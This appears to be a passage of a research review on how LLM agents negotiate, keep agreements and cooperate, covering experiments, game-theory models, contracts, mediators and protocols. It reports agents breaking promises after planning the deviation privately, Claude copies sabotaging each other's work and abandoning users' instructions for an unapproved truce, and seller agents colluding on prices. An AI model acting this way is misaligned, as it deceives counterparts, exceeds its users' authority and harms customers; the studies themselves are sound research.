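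Two measures come from the curve. Burstiness is the top speed of concession, which is a × b after rescaling both numbers to lie between 0 and 1. The Concession-Rigidity Index is the share of the talks outside the fastest stretch, or

1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T),

where T is the number of turns. In a six-turn negotiation with a = 0.8, the fast stretch lasts 1.65 turns and the index is about 0.72. With a = 0.25 it lasts 5.3 turns and the index is 0.12.

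When they could talk freely, human buyers scored 0.64 on this index and human sellers 0.72, meaning they made most of their concessions in a short burst. LLM sellers scored similarly, at 0.56 to 0.74. LLM buyers scored between 0.008 and 0.39, and their burstiness was also lower (0.18 to 0.29, compared with 0.39 for people).

A low score on the index can come from a buyer that hardly moves as well as from a flexible one, because a flat curve has no fast stretch. The GPT-4.1-mini buyers scored 0.008. *LLM Rationalis?* calls them over-compliant, yet their typical anchor and their median deal price were both $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept. The sellers in these talks were the compliant ones, often revealing their limit early and settling for no surplus. The individual curves are also uncertain, because each has four parameters and the talks lasted only five or six turns.

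The researchers then gave one or both sides better or worse alternatives and more or less time pressure. GPT-4o-mini pairs with background information about the house settled at a median of $225,000 in all six scenarios, whether the seller was desperate or had other interested buyers. People would normally use such an advantage. The prompts may partly explain the unchanged price, since those published for these scenarios gave the buyer a target of $225,000.

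*LLM Rationalis?* gives no breakdown rate, but unresponsive offers could cause breakdowns. A buyer that stays at $225,000 gets a bargain if that is the lowest price the seller will accept, but gets no deal if the seller needs $226,000.

### Knowing what the other side wants

If agents fail because they misread each other, accurate information should help. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, using a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery date, warranty and the value of the buyer's old car. Each side had private weights for the terms. In some games, one or both sides got a ranked list of the other's priorities, with advice to use it as leverage and never concede anything for free.

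The list was accurate and came from the experimenters, so the agents could use it without trusting a rival. The two sides' permitted ranges overlapped on every term, and each side's reservation value was the value of its worst permitted contract, so a deal was always possible and every failure was a breakdown.

The table shows the results for 100 games per condition. The scores are for Qwen3-235B. A score of 0 is no better for the agent than walking away, and a score of 1 is its ideal contract.

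| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal, Qwen3-235B (%) | No deal, DeepSeek-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13 | 11 |
| Buyer only | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12 | 5 |
| Seller only | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22 | 10 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14 | 8 |

Sellers that knew the buyer's priorities got worse deals than sellers that didn't, and the buyers benefited. The rise in breakdowns to 22% may be due to chance. When Cosentino and colleagues reran the "neither" condition for another test, the breakdown rate was 5% instead of 13%. DeepSeek-R1 also showed no such rise.

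Halfway through the talks, informed buyers scored above 0.7 on a measure of how accurately their reasoning identified the seller's top five priorities, but the agents generally didn't get better terms in return for their concessions. Cosentino and colleagues checked whether each revised offer moved towards what the agent believed the other side wanted, and whether it also improved the terms the agent itself cared about most. A good bargainer does both in the same offer. When these agents made a concession, their own top terms typically stayed about the same or got worse, and the side with the extra information tended to get the least in return.

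Sellers, for example, often gave up the model or interior they preferred. On average, the final price was within $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way instead. The price depended much more on the first figure anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix this by making each agent write down what it would give and what it would ask for before every offer. Among informed agents, breakdowns rose from 13% to 20%, which could be chance, and the deals were no more efficient. In one game, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for $7,000 for its old car. The seller added accessories but cut the allowance for the old car back to $5,000. Each package made sense by itself, but the seller's undid the exchange the buyer had just proposed.

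Most of the evidence here suggests that these talks broke down because the agents bargained poorly, and in particular because they couldn't connect one offer to the next. They may also have misjudged each other's limits, which the list didn't include. Ignorance of the other side's priorities can't be the cause, and distrust seems unlikely.

### A rejected offer isn't a breakdown

An agent can also be too careful to avoid rejection. For *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recruited 216 people to trade coloured chips in groups of three. Everyone valued a green chip at $0.50, but each player had private values for the other colours. Each game had nine proposals, and players kept any chips they didn't trade.

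The researchers replayed the same games with groups of LLM agents and with groups of Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this game. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each set of values the other players might have. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, based on its own profit and the chance that someone accepts. When a player rejects a trade, the agent rules out the values at which that player would have accepted.

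The table shows the percentage of the largest possible total gain that each kind of group achieved. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

| Group | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 59 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 62 | 54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42 | 42 | 37 |
| Bayesian agents | 74 | 80 | 73 |

The Bayesian agents did best even though other players often rejected their proposals. GPT-4o's proposals were usually accepted, and people's acceptance rate was in between. With three colours of chip, an accepted proposal earned its proposer an average of $3.17 among the Bayesian agents, $1.21 among people and $0.44 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o gave away nearly 1.8 chips for every chip it received.

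People and GPT-4o therefore reached similar totals in different ways. Accepting early can also mean missing a better trade. In one game, a player took a trade worth $1.80 and one turn later no longer had the chips for one worth $2.00. An agent that turns down a fair offer may be waiting for a better one.

The Bayesian agents assumed that the others would accept any trade with a positive gain, which was true because they only played against copies of themselves. Against people who reject lopsided offers on principle, the same strategy could cause talks to break down.

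### Deals that should have failed

In the two-colour game, Gemini lost about 31 cents on average when its proposals were accepted, although it was instructed never to propose a trade that lost money. Each of these trades would count as a success if success were measured by agreement.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated sales of real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Each of nine models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price, only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and only the buyer knew its budget. The researchers set the budget at five levels, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

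At the lowest level, no price is within both agents' limits. Each level accounted for a fifth of the games, so two agents that kept to their limits could agree in at most 80% of them. A pair that always agreed would have a higher agreement rate, but at least a fifth of its deals would break one or both agents' limits.

GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B, two of the weakest models, had above-average deal rates at every budget level, but they also broke their limits most often. As a buyer, Qwen2.5-7B had an over-budget rate of 11.8%, and as a seller it had a below-cost rate of 7.9%. GPT-3.5's rates were 6.3% and 5.8%. Among the stronger models, GPT-4.1's over-budget rate was 2.2% and o4-mini's below-cost rate was 0.3%. When the buyer's budget was below cost, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of selling at a loss was almost 18.5%.

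Some buyers made deals that were worse than no deal, even though they stayed within budget. With a budget 20% above the retail price, several models sometimes paid more than retail. A buyer that can get the same product elsewhere at the retail price shouldn't pay more than that, whatever its budget, but these agents seem to have treated the budget as their limit. They had often told the seller their budget when asked, even though their prompt said not to reveal it unless necessary, and the seller then asked for a price close to it.

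Larger budgets also made buyers less persistent. These buyers tended to accept the first price within budget, and their average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller than at the budget level with the largest discounts.

Zhu and colleagues call a negotiation deadlocked if it reaches 30 rounds without a deal or a clear refusal. This happened most to weak buyers with low budgets, which kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum. When the budget was below cost, no deal was possible, so the deadlock wasted time but did not lose a sale.

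An agent can also give away everything it has. Wall Street Journal journalists talked an AI agent into handing over all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The journalists were trying to outwit the agent, which is a harder test than bargaining with another agent that is also trying to make a normal sale.

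Agreement rates are therefore informative only alongside how often the agents agreed when a deal was possible and how often they refused when it wasn't. Making an agent more trusting could raise the first figure and lower the second, and the overall rate would not show that the agents were accepting more deals they should have refused.

### Unequal agents and real goods

A weak agent can do harm without breaking any limit. Zhu and colleagues compared pairings of agents on 39 cases that ended in a deal under every pairing. A DeepSeek-R1 buyer got 6.1% off the retail price from a DeepSeek-R1 seller and 17.4% off from a GPT-3.5 seller. The average payment was 14% lower with the GPT-3.5 seller, and the seller's profit must have fallen by more than that, because its costs stayed the same. Against a DeepSeek-R1 seller, a weak buyer paid only 1% to 2% more than a DeepSeek-R1 buyer did. These averages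 mostly reflect house prices, since the typical payment was over $1.4 million.

More recent trials used real belongings. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded in a Slack channel on behalf of the company's employees, without consulting them during the bargaining. The agents of 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, according to Mint's *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace where AI agents bought and sold*. More than 500 items were on offer, but many of the unsold ones may have had no interested buyer, so they can't all be counted as failed negotiations.

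Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people, once for real and three times for study. In two of the runs, some agents were based on Claude Opus 4.5 and others on the smaller Haiku 4.5. El Periódico de Ceuta's *Claude recibe dinero real y logra beneficios sin ayuda humana* reports that the Opus agents earned $2.68 more when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average deal was worth about $22, so each difference is more than a tenth of the price. The people with weaker agents didn't notice, and rated their deals about as fair as the others did. One agent also bought its owner a snowboard that the owner already had.

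The snowboard example suggests that talks may also fail because an agent misjudges what its owner wants. Laboratory games leave out this cause because each agent in them knows exactly what its side wants. For Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to exchange and chatted briefly with Claude about their taste. Their agents then traded the books with one another. The agents' rankings of ten books agreed with the owners' own rankings on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

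Anthropic considers 61% surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, but an agent with that accuracy still gets roughly two comparisons in five wrong. It will refuse some swaps its owner would like and accept others its owner wouldn't, even if it bargains well and the other side is honest. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their owners, not because they traded badly. When it reran the trading many times, the choice of model affected results more than the agents' instructions did.

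### Separating distrust from lack of skill

So far, poor bargaining is better supported than distrust as a cause of breakdown. Agents failed to reach deals even when they had accurate information that they didn't have to take on trust, and in Sarker and colleagues' game, hard bargainers often rejected acceptable packages from proposers they trusted. But most of these experiments weren't designed to detect distrust. Measuring how much it contributes to breakdowns would require keeping the agent the same and changing only what it knows about the other side's reliability.

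One model could play the buyer in every game, with the same prompt and a maximum price of 90. Ordinary software would play the seller, so that the buyer always reads the same messages, including a claim that the seller can't go below 86. The buyer would also see an audited record showing that either 95 or 50 of this seller's last 100 claims about its limit were true. The seller's real limit would have to match the record, so it would be 86 in 95% of games with the first record and in 50% of games with the second. In the rest, it would be 70.

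Suppose the buyer then makes one final offer of either 88 or 80. As calculated earlier, the buyer should believe the claim only if it is at least 80% likely to be true. After the 95% record, a skilled buyer offers 88 and always gets a deal. After the 50% record, it is right to distrust the claim and offer 80, even though this distrust makes the talks fail in the half of games where the limit really is 86.

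A real model might fail in 8% of games after the good record and 38% after the poor one (invented figures). The 8% would be failures to use good information, and the 30-point difference would be the effect of distrust. If the two rates were the same, the record would not have affected how often talks failed, whatever the agent wrote about trust in its reasoning. The buyer's profit matters too, because an agent that always offers 88 never has talks break down but overpays sellers that would have accepted 80.

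In a third set of games, the buyer would see the seller's actual limit and have several rounds to bargain. Trust would no longer matter, so any remaining breakdowns would come from holding out, rigid offers or errors.

The two records should use identical wording apart from the number, since a warmer description of the seller could make the buyer more agreeable regardless of the number. A control record about something irrelevant, such as how quickly the seller answers messages, would show whether any high number has the same effect. The experiment would also need more than the 100 games per condition that Cosentino and colleagues used, because reliably telling a 10% breakdown rate from a 20% one takes about 200 per condition.

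Researchers could then repeat the whole experiment with a stronger model. If that model failed less often when given the seller's limit but just as often when shown the 50% record, better bargaining would not have removed the breakdowns caused by distrust. Preventing those breakdowns would require a more reliable seller or some proof of the seller's limit.

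## Will an agreement be kept, and what can enforce it?

Suppose a buyer and a seller agree on a price of 80, with 60 paid in advance and 20 on delivery. The seller gains 10 if it delivers the item, but 60 if it keeps both the item and the advance. The buyer can foresee that the seller will prefer to keep both, so it may refuse a deal that both sides want. This can happen even when neither side has lied or misjudged the other's limit, because the seller can't bind itself now to do something that won't be in its interest later.

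The political scientist James Fearon called this a commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which asked why states fight when fighting destroys part of what they want. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states share something worth 100 a year for three years. If they fight now, each has an even chance of taking all 300 and loses 20 in the war, so each expects 130. An even split would give each of them 150. But after the first year, one state will be strong enough to win 90% of the time. With 200 still to come, it could expect 160 from fighting, compared with 100 from honouring the split, while its rival could expect nothing from a fight. Even if the rising state handed over the whole of the first year's 100, the rival would do better by fighting now, when it expects 130. So they fight, and together lose 40 that a binding promise to keep the even split would have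 saved.

The same thing can happen in trade. A supplier's agent offers a low price for three years, but by the second year the buyer will have rebuilt its systems around the supplier's parts, and the supplier will be able to charge more. A buyer that expects this may turn down the offer even if the first-year price is good. Honesty doesn't solve the problem, since a supplier that sincerely intends to keep its word today may still raise the price later.

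### How much the future has to matter

An agreement can hold without an enforcer if breaking it costs the cheat enough future business. The standard model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both parties choose in each round whether to keep the agreement or break it. A party's payoff in a round is one of four amounts:

- R, the reward, if both keep the agreement,
- T, the temptation, if it breaks the agreement while the other keeps it,
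- P, the punishment, if both break it,
- S, the sucker's payoff, if it keeps the agreement while the other breaks it.

T is the largest, followed by R, P and S. After each round, the parties meet again with probability δ. (An impatient party also has a lower δ, because it values later payoffs less.) Suppose each party keeps the agreement until the other breaks it, and then breaks it in every later round. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. Against such a partner, a party that always keeps the agreement expects

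R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A party that breaks it gets T once and P from then on, which comes to T + δP / (1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for T, R, P and S, the agreement is self-enforcing if δ is at least 2/4, or 0.5.

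In the opening example only the seller can cheat, but the same condition applies if the buyer never returns after a betrayal. T is 60, R is 10 and P is 0, so δ must be at least 50/60, or about 0.83. If the advance is only 20, the threshold falls to 0.5. With an advance of 10 or less, the seller gains nothing by cheating, even on the last order.

The parties also mustn't know which round is the last. If they did, the seller would keep the final advance without delivering, so the buyer wouldn't pay it. The order before that would then have no future business to protect it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier order, back to the first.

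The threat also depends on the victim recognising the cheat, and an owner can rename an agent or start a new copy. Suppose the victim recognises the cheat with probability q and otherwise acts as if nothing had happened. With the payoffs above, the agreement holds only if q is at least (1 − δ) / δ, which is 1/4 when δ is 0.8 and 2/3 when δ is 0.6. An agent that exists for one conversation has no future business of its own, so repeated dealing can deter it from cheating only if its instructions or memory make it take account of its owner's future business.

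### Doubt about the partner

So far each party has been sure that the other will reciprocate. Now suppose the partner follows grim trigger with probability p and otherwise breaks the agreement every time. A party can test the partner by keeping the agreement in the first round and continuing to keep it only if the partner did too.

At δ = 0.6, keeping the agreement with a reciprocator is worth 3 / 0.4 = 7.5 and breaking it from the start is worth 5 + 0.6 / 0.4 = 6.5, so cooperating gains 1. If the partner always breaks the agreement, cooperating in the first round loses 1, because the party gets 0 instead of 1 in that round and 1 in every later round either way. By Coleman's rule for relying on a promise, the party should cooperate if p is at least 1 / (1 + 1), or 1/2.

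At δ = 0.8, keeping the agreement with a reciprocator is worth 15 and breaking it is worth 9. The gain is now 6 and the possible loss from the test is still only 1, so the party needs a trust of 1/7. At δ = 0.5 the gain is zero, and the party would have to be certain that its partner will reciprocate.

These thresholds assume that a bad partner reveals itself at once, but a patient cheat won't. Suppose a seller plans to disappear with an advance of 60 on its second order, which it expects to get with probability 0.8. If the first order carries an advance of 20, delivering it is worth 10 + 0.8 × 60 = 58 to the seller, compared with 20 for disappearing immediately. The seller will therefore deliver the first order, and the delivery will tell the buyer almost nothing about whether the seller is honest.

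The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how parties can overcome such doubts in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He calls a side trustworthy if it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Each side needs a minimum level of trust to cooperate, so two trustworthy sides can remain in conflict if neither trusts the other enough. Kydd's remedy is reassurance, a gesture that gives up more than an untrustworthy side would be willing to lose. He interprets the Soviet Union's arms concessions in the late 1980s as reassurance.

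Suppose a seller that plans to stay expects further orders with δ = 0.9, so the relationship is worth 10 / 0.1 = 100 to it. A seller that plans to vanish with the first advance can gain only 60. If the seller first has to spend 80 on tools useful only for this buyer's orders, the honest seller still gains 20, while the cheat loses 20. Either seller can send a friendly message for free, so by this reasoning it shouldn't reassure the buyer, although small talk did make the agents of Buyl and colleagues easier to persuade.

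### Promises that LLM agents break

LLM agents often break promises when nothing enforces them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave each of nine models a promise it had supposedly made in a one-round game, then let it choose its real action in private. Across six games and groups of three to five players, the models broke the promise in 56.6% of scenarios. In games with two possible actions, they took more than 70% of the opportunities to gain by breaking it. Most models usually did not mention in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

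An agent may treat a promise assigned by an experimenter as less binding than one it chose. In a second study by the same group, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds. Each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement of its own choosing and then acted. After each round, the agents saw what everyone had done and scored one another's trustworthiness.

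How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in a game where the reward depended on the lowest effort in the group, but it did 61.9% of the time in one where somebody had to volunteer. Across games, the rate ranged from 15.3% to 96.7% for GPT-5.2 and from 10.2% to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick. Where the rates were highest, the models had usually described the deviation in their private plans beforehand.

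A broken promise doesn't always hurt the other agents. In one game, five diners split a bill equally. Each earns 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one, but each diner earns more by ordering the expensive meal, whatever the others order. Both GPT and Llama groups broke almost every promise. The GPT agents announced the cheap meal, ordered the expensive one and earned 2.00, while the Llama agents did the opposite and earned 2.99.

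Mixed groups were much riskier for Llama. A single Llama agent among four GPT agents earned 0.82 a round while the others averaged 2.37, and among four Claude agents it earned 0.02 while the others averaged 2.62. Llama tended to order cheap when the others announced cheap, but the others then ordered expensive. The gap in earnings lasted all ten rounds. Llama's losses were worse when it spoke last, because it then heard more announcements to rely on.

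When Claude and GPT played together, they soon stopped lying but didn't start cooperating. In the first round, both said they would order the cheap option and then ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time. A few rounds later, they truthfully announced that they would order the expensive one. Their trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, while their earnings stayed at 2.00. They had learned to trust each other's statements, which is different from expecting cooperation. A developer who used those scores to decide whether to pay in advance could lose money.

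*Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that an agent could never have kept because its deployment doesn't give it the necessary abilities. The threat of losing future business can't make such an agent deliver, so a buyer has to check what the agent can do before relying on its offer.

Agents can also stick to agreements that nobody enforces. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes three copies of one Claude model that were each told to move the same software to a different programming language. The copies didn't know about one another at first, but they soon began sabotaging each other's work, for example by disabling accounts and running scripts that killed rival processes. Of the 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

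In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave way. One agent's private reasoning shows it looking for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own language. Keeping the agreement was a problem for the losers' users, who had never approved it and whose instructions the losers abandoned to honour it. The agents were all copies of one model, so the result may not carry over to agents from rival companies.

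### Comparing four ways to support cooperation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, used four games to test which arrangements make cooperation worthwhile for agents that care only about their own points.

| Game | All cooperate | All defect | The temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 each | 1 each | Defecting on a cooperator pays 3 and leaves the cooperator 0. |
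| Traveler's dilemma | 5 each | 2 each | Naming a price of 4 against a price of 5 pays 6 and leaves the other 2. |
| Trust game | 10 each | 4 each | The party that receives an investment can keep all 20 and leave the investor 0. |
| Public goods, three players | 1.5 each | 1 each | A player that keeps its money while the others contribute gets 2 and leaves them 1 each. |

The trust game is close to paying in advance, because one party invests and the other decides whether to share the proceeds.

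The researchers added one of these mechanisms at a time:

- Repetition. The same players meet again with probability 0.8 and see the last three rounds.
- Reputation. Players change partners each round and see a partner's recent record. One version shows only that record, and a fuller one adds the records of the partner's past partners, and so on.
- Mediation. Players can hand their decision to a mediator that follows a published plan.
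- Contracts. Players can agree to payments between them that depend on what each one does.

For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a plan or a contract, and the agents voted on which to use. Each agent could then delegate or sign, or refuse.

Six models played in every combination three times, making more than 50,000 decisions in total. Newer models have since replaced all six. The table gives average scores across the four games, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. "Gemini (R)" is Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on, and "Gemini" is the same model with reasoning off.

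| Mechanism | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini (R) | Gemini | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Reputation, partner only | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
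| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all support full cooperation among rational players. Where the game repeats, this requires that future rounds be likely enough. The proof for repetition uses the grim trigger argument above. In their prisoner's dilemma, the threshold for δ is (3 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 0.5, well below the 0.8 they used. The large differences in the table therefore come from how the models used the mechanisms. The proof also doesn't rule out everyone continuing to defect.

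Reputation did worst, partly because agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record, so a good reputation brought little benefit. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts and mediators are easier for a model to understand than a record, which it first has to interpret. He also points out that the agents had no way to agree on what counted as good behaviour, and that another design could change the ranking.

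Some scores are above 1 because contracts let some agents earn more than their share of the payoff from full cooperation. Claude scored only 0.56 because it was sometimes too generous. So even when the average is 0.80, some agents can be giving up too much for a reliable deal.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users switching to whichever models earned most. Without a mechanism, the average score fell to 0.02. It rose to 0.99 with repetition and to 1.00 with mediation or contracts, as GPT-4o and other weak performers lost ground. The simulation method doesn't work for reputation. The result is encouraging because it suggests that, with these mechanisms, competition need not reward ruthless agents, but it covers only six models and four simple games. The software also carried out every payment and every mediator's plan, so the agents faced no uncertainty about enforcement.

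### Contracts that agents write

In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, the players could sign a contract that makes anyone who defects on a cooperator pay that cooperator 1.5. Defecting on a cooperator would then earn 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, less than the 2 from mutual cooperation. Cooperating with a defector would earn 1.5 instead of 0, more than the 1 from mutual defection. Each player would do better by cooperating whatever the other does, so neither would need to trust the other to cooperate, but both would need to be sure that a defector will pay.

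For the seller with the advance of 60, a fine of 50 is enough to make delivery at least as profitable as cheating. If a court or marketplace catches only half of the cheats, the fine must be 100, because deterrence depends on the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. An agent with no money and no legal identity can't pay either fine, so someone has to hold a deposit beforehand or make its owner liable.

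A smart contract can hold the money for a deal and pay it out when certain conditions are met. It is a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. In an example from *The Agent Economy* (2026), one agent hires another for a computation and deposits the fee in a smart contract, which releases it after verifying a cryptographic proof that the work is complete. The agents have to trust the code and the blockchain that runs it instead of each other.

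ARIA's interview *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes a project that combined this with negotiation. ARIA, a British public research funder, paid for the work under its Scaling Trust programme. Samuele Marro, who led the team, says agents can come up with useful contracts and write them as smart contracts, which enforces them in a way that "cannot be undermined". The interview gives no success rates, so it supports the claim that agents can do this but not that they do it reliably.

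Marro's claim about enforcement is plausible when a payment depends on something the program can check, but it is too strong for most goods. A blockchain can confirm that a payment of 60 has arrived, but somebody has to report whether the parcel contained the right item, and a seller that can bribe or fool that person doesn't need to attack the code. Marro and the two colleagues he names also co-wrote *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026), which argues for agents that are intrinsically prosocial.

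The value of enforcement also depends on the contract's terms. In CoopEval's trust game, only 50% to 67% of the contracts proposed by most models made cooperation a stable choice, although the figure for Claude was 83%. A program would enforce the remaining contracts too. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) found that agents perform poorly at a bargaining task when the two sides' positions are unequal, which is when the weaker party most needs good terms.

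A contract that nobody can leave may be wasteful. Suppose that after the buyer and seller have agreed on 80, another customer offers the seller 120. If the seller can leave by paying the buyer 25, both end up with a surplus of 25 instead of 10. Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser studied such exit fees for software agents in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (2001). They found that a party that wants to leave may still stay, hoping that the other will leave first and pay the fee.

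### Mediators

A mediator can support cooperation without any payments. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could publish a plan to cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and to defect for the one who delegates if only one does. A player that delegates gets 2 if the other player also delegates, and otherwise does as well as it would have done by defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, so a player can do it without trusting the other player.

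The players must instead trust the mediator to follow its published plan, treat them impartially and not misuse the authority they have given it. In bargaining, a mediator may also learn both sides' limits, and a dishonest one could sell the buyer's limit to the seller. A mediator with many clients has more future business to lose than a seller that trades once, so the prospect of repeat business can keep the mediator honest even when it can't do the same for the traders.

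Agents also have to use the mediator well. In CoopEval, between 80% and 89% of the proposed plans for the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game made delegating a stable choice, but the figure was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but still randomised to "stay unpredictable". *AI Mediators* (2026), a position paper, argues for mediation before agents meet, while people are designing them.

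### Protocols that check each step

A protocol is a set of rules for the messages and actions that agents exchange, and software can check whether agents follow some of those rules as the talks proceed. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, each bidder first sends a fingerprint of its bid, a string that is easy to compute from the bid but practically impossible to reverse. After bidding closes, each bidder reveals its bid, and anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. Bidders can't change their bids after seeing the others, so they don't have to trust each other on this point.

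The design in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) includes fingerprints of this kind. It builds on Agent2Agent, Google's standard for communication between agents, which governs how messages travel but not whether a negotiation is fair or efficient. The design adds a layer that reads each message before delivery and rejects it if it breaks a rule. For example, an offer can't give away more than 100% of something, and nobody can move the deadline.

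An experiment tested this with two small Llama models, with 30 runs per condition. Two agents divided 100 units of A and 100 units of B. One agent valued A at 2 a unit and B at 1, and the other valued A at 1 and B at 2. Giving each agent all of the good it prefers creates a total value of 400, while splitting both goods evenly creates 300, or 75% of the maximum.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
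|---|---|---|
| Agreement in free conversation (%) | 90 | 93.3 |
| Agreement with fixed message types (%) | 100 | 100 |
| Share of maximum value per deal, free conversation (%) | 75.3 | 76.1 |
| Same, fixed message types (%) | 75.8 | 83.5 |
| Same, fixed message types and checks (%) | 78.2 | 82.8 |

Albayaydh and Zhao found that at least two of Llama 3.1's three apparent failures in free conversation were agreements that their software had missed, so adding structure did little to raise the agreement rate. The checks roughly halved the spread of Llama 3.1's results, but the change for Llama 4 Scout was small enough to be chance. Llama 3.1's deals were barely better than an even split in every condition, because checking whether an offer is valid doesn't help an agent find a good one.

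They also ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid one's true value. The item always went to the bidder with the highest value. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly its value of 90 in all 30 auctions, while Llama 3.1's winning bid matched its value in only one. Rewarding honest bids therefore doesn't guarantee them, and an owner who changes an agent's model may change how it bids without anyone noticing. In a third task, three agents tried to divide up jobs and reached agreement in one of 24 attempts.

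Unlike these checks, the system described in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) covers what happens after the deal. The client and the provider sign a contract in formal language, and a gatekeeper program called an Airlock requires proof before each action that it complies with the contract. The Airlock can hold a payment until the provider proves that the work is complete, then release it without asking the client, so neither side can cheat the other at that point. The guarantee applies even to malicious agents, because the Airlock checks their actions and doesn't depend on their reasoning.

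Both parties still have to trust whoever runs the Airlock and trust that the formal contract captures what they meant. Writing such a contract is realistic for payments, bookings and access to documents. It is much harder for a promise to write a good report, because nobody can define "good" precisely enough to prove that a report is good.

### Agreements that harm outsiders

The zone of agreement depends only on the limits of the parties who must consent to the deal. Suppose three sellers, who will each accept no less than 70, compete for a buyer who will pay at most 90. Competition should push the price down towards 70. If the sellers agree among themselves to charge 88, they all gain, and the buyer's surplus falls from nearly 20 to 2.

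The condition for a self-enforcing agreement shows when such a cartel will last. Let M be the sellers' total profit at the fixed price, and let n sellers share it equally. A seller that undercuts the others slightly takes nearly all of M once, and then competition reduces its profit to zero. T is therefore M, R is M / n and P is 0, so the cartel holds if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

That is 2/3 for three sellers and 7/8 for eight. Anything that makes ordinary agreements easier to keep, such as frequent dealings or reliable records, also helps the cartel.

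Anthropic tested groups of three to eight seller agents that had the same wholesale cost and instructions to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. The agents were all Claude models, and similar agents may find it easier to settle on one price without talking.

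Collusion could fail even among agents this similar. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could communicate, but they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which cut everyone's earnings. The matched prices, by contrast, would have hurt the agents' customers.

Tewolde argues that researchers should ask who gains from cooperation and who is harmed by it, rather than assume that more cooperation is safer. A marketplace that offers enforceable contracts could refuse to enforce any that fix prices between rival sellers. It would have more trouble stopping sellers that coordinate prices only by reading a public board, because there is no contract to refuse and buyers use the same board to compare offers.
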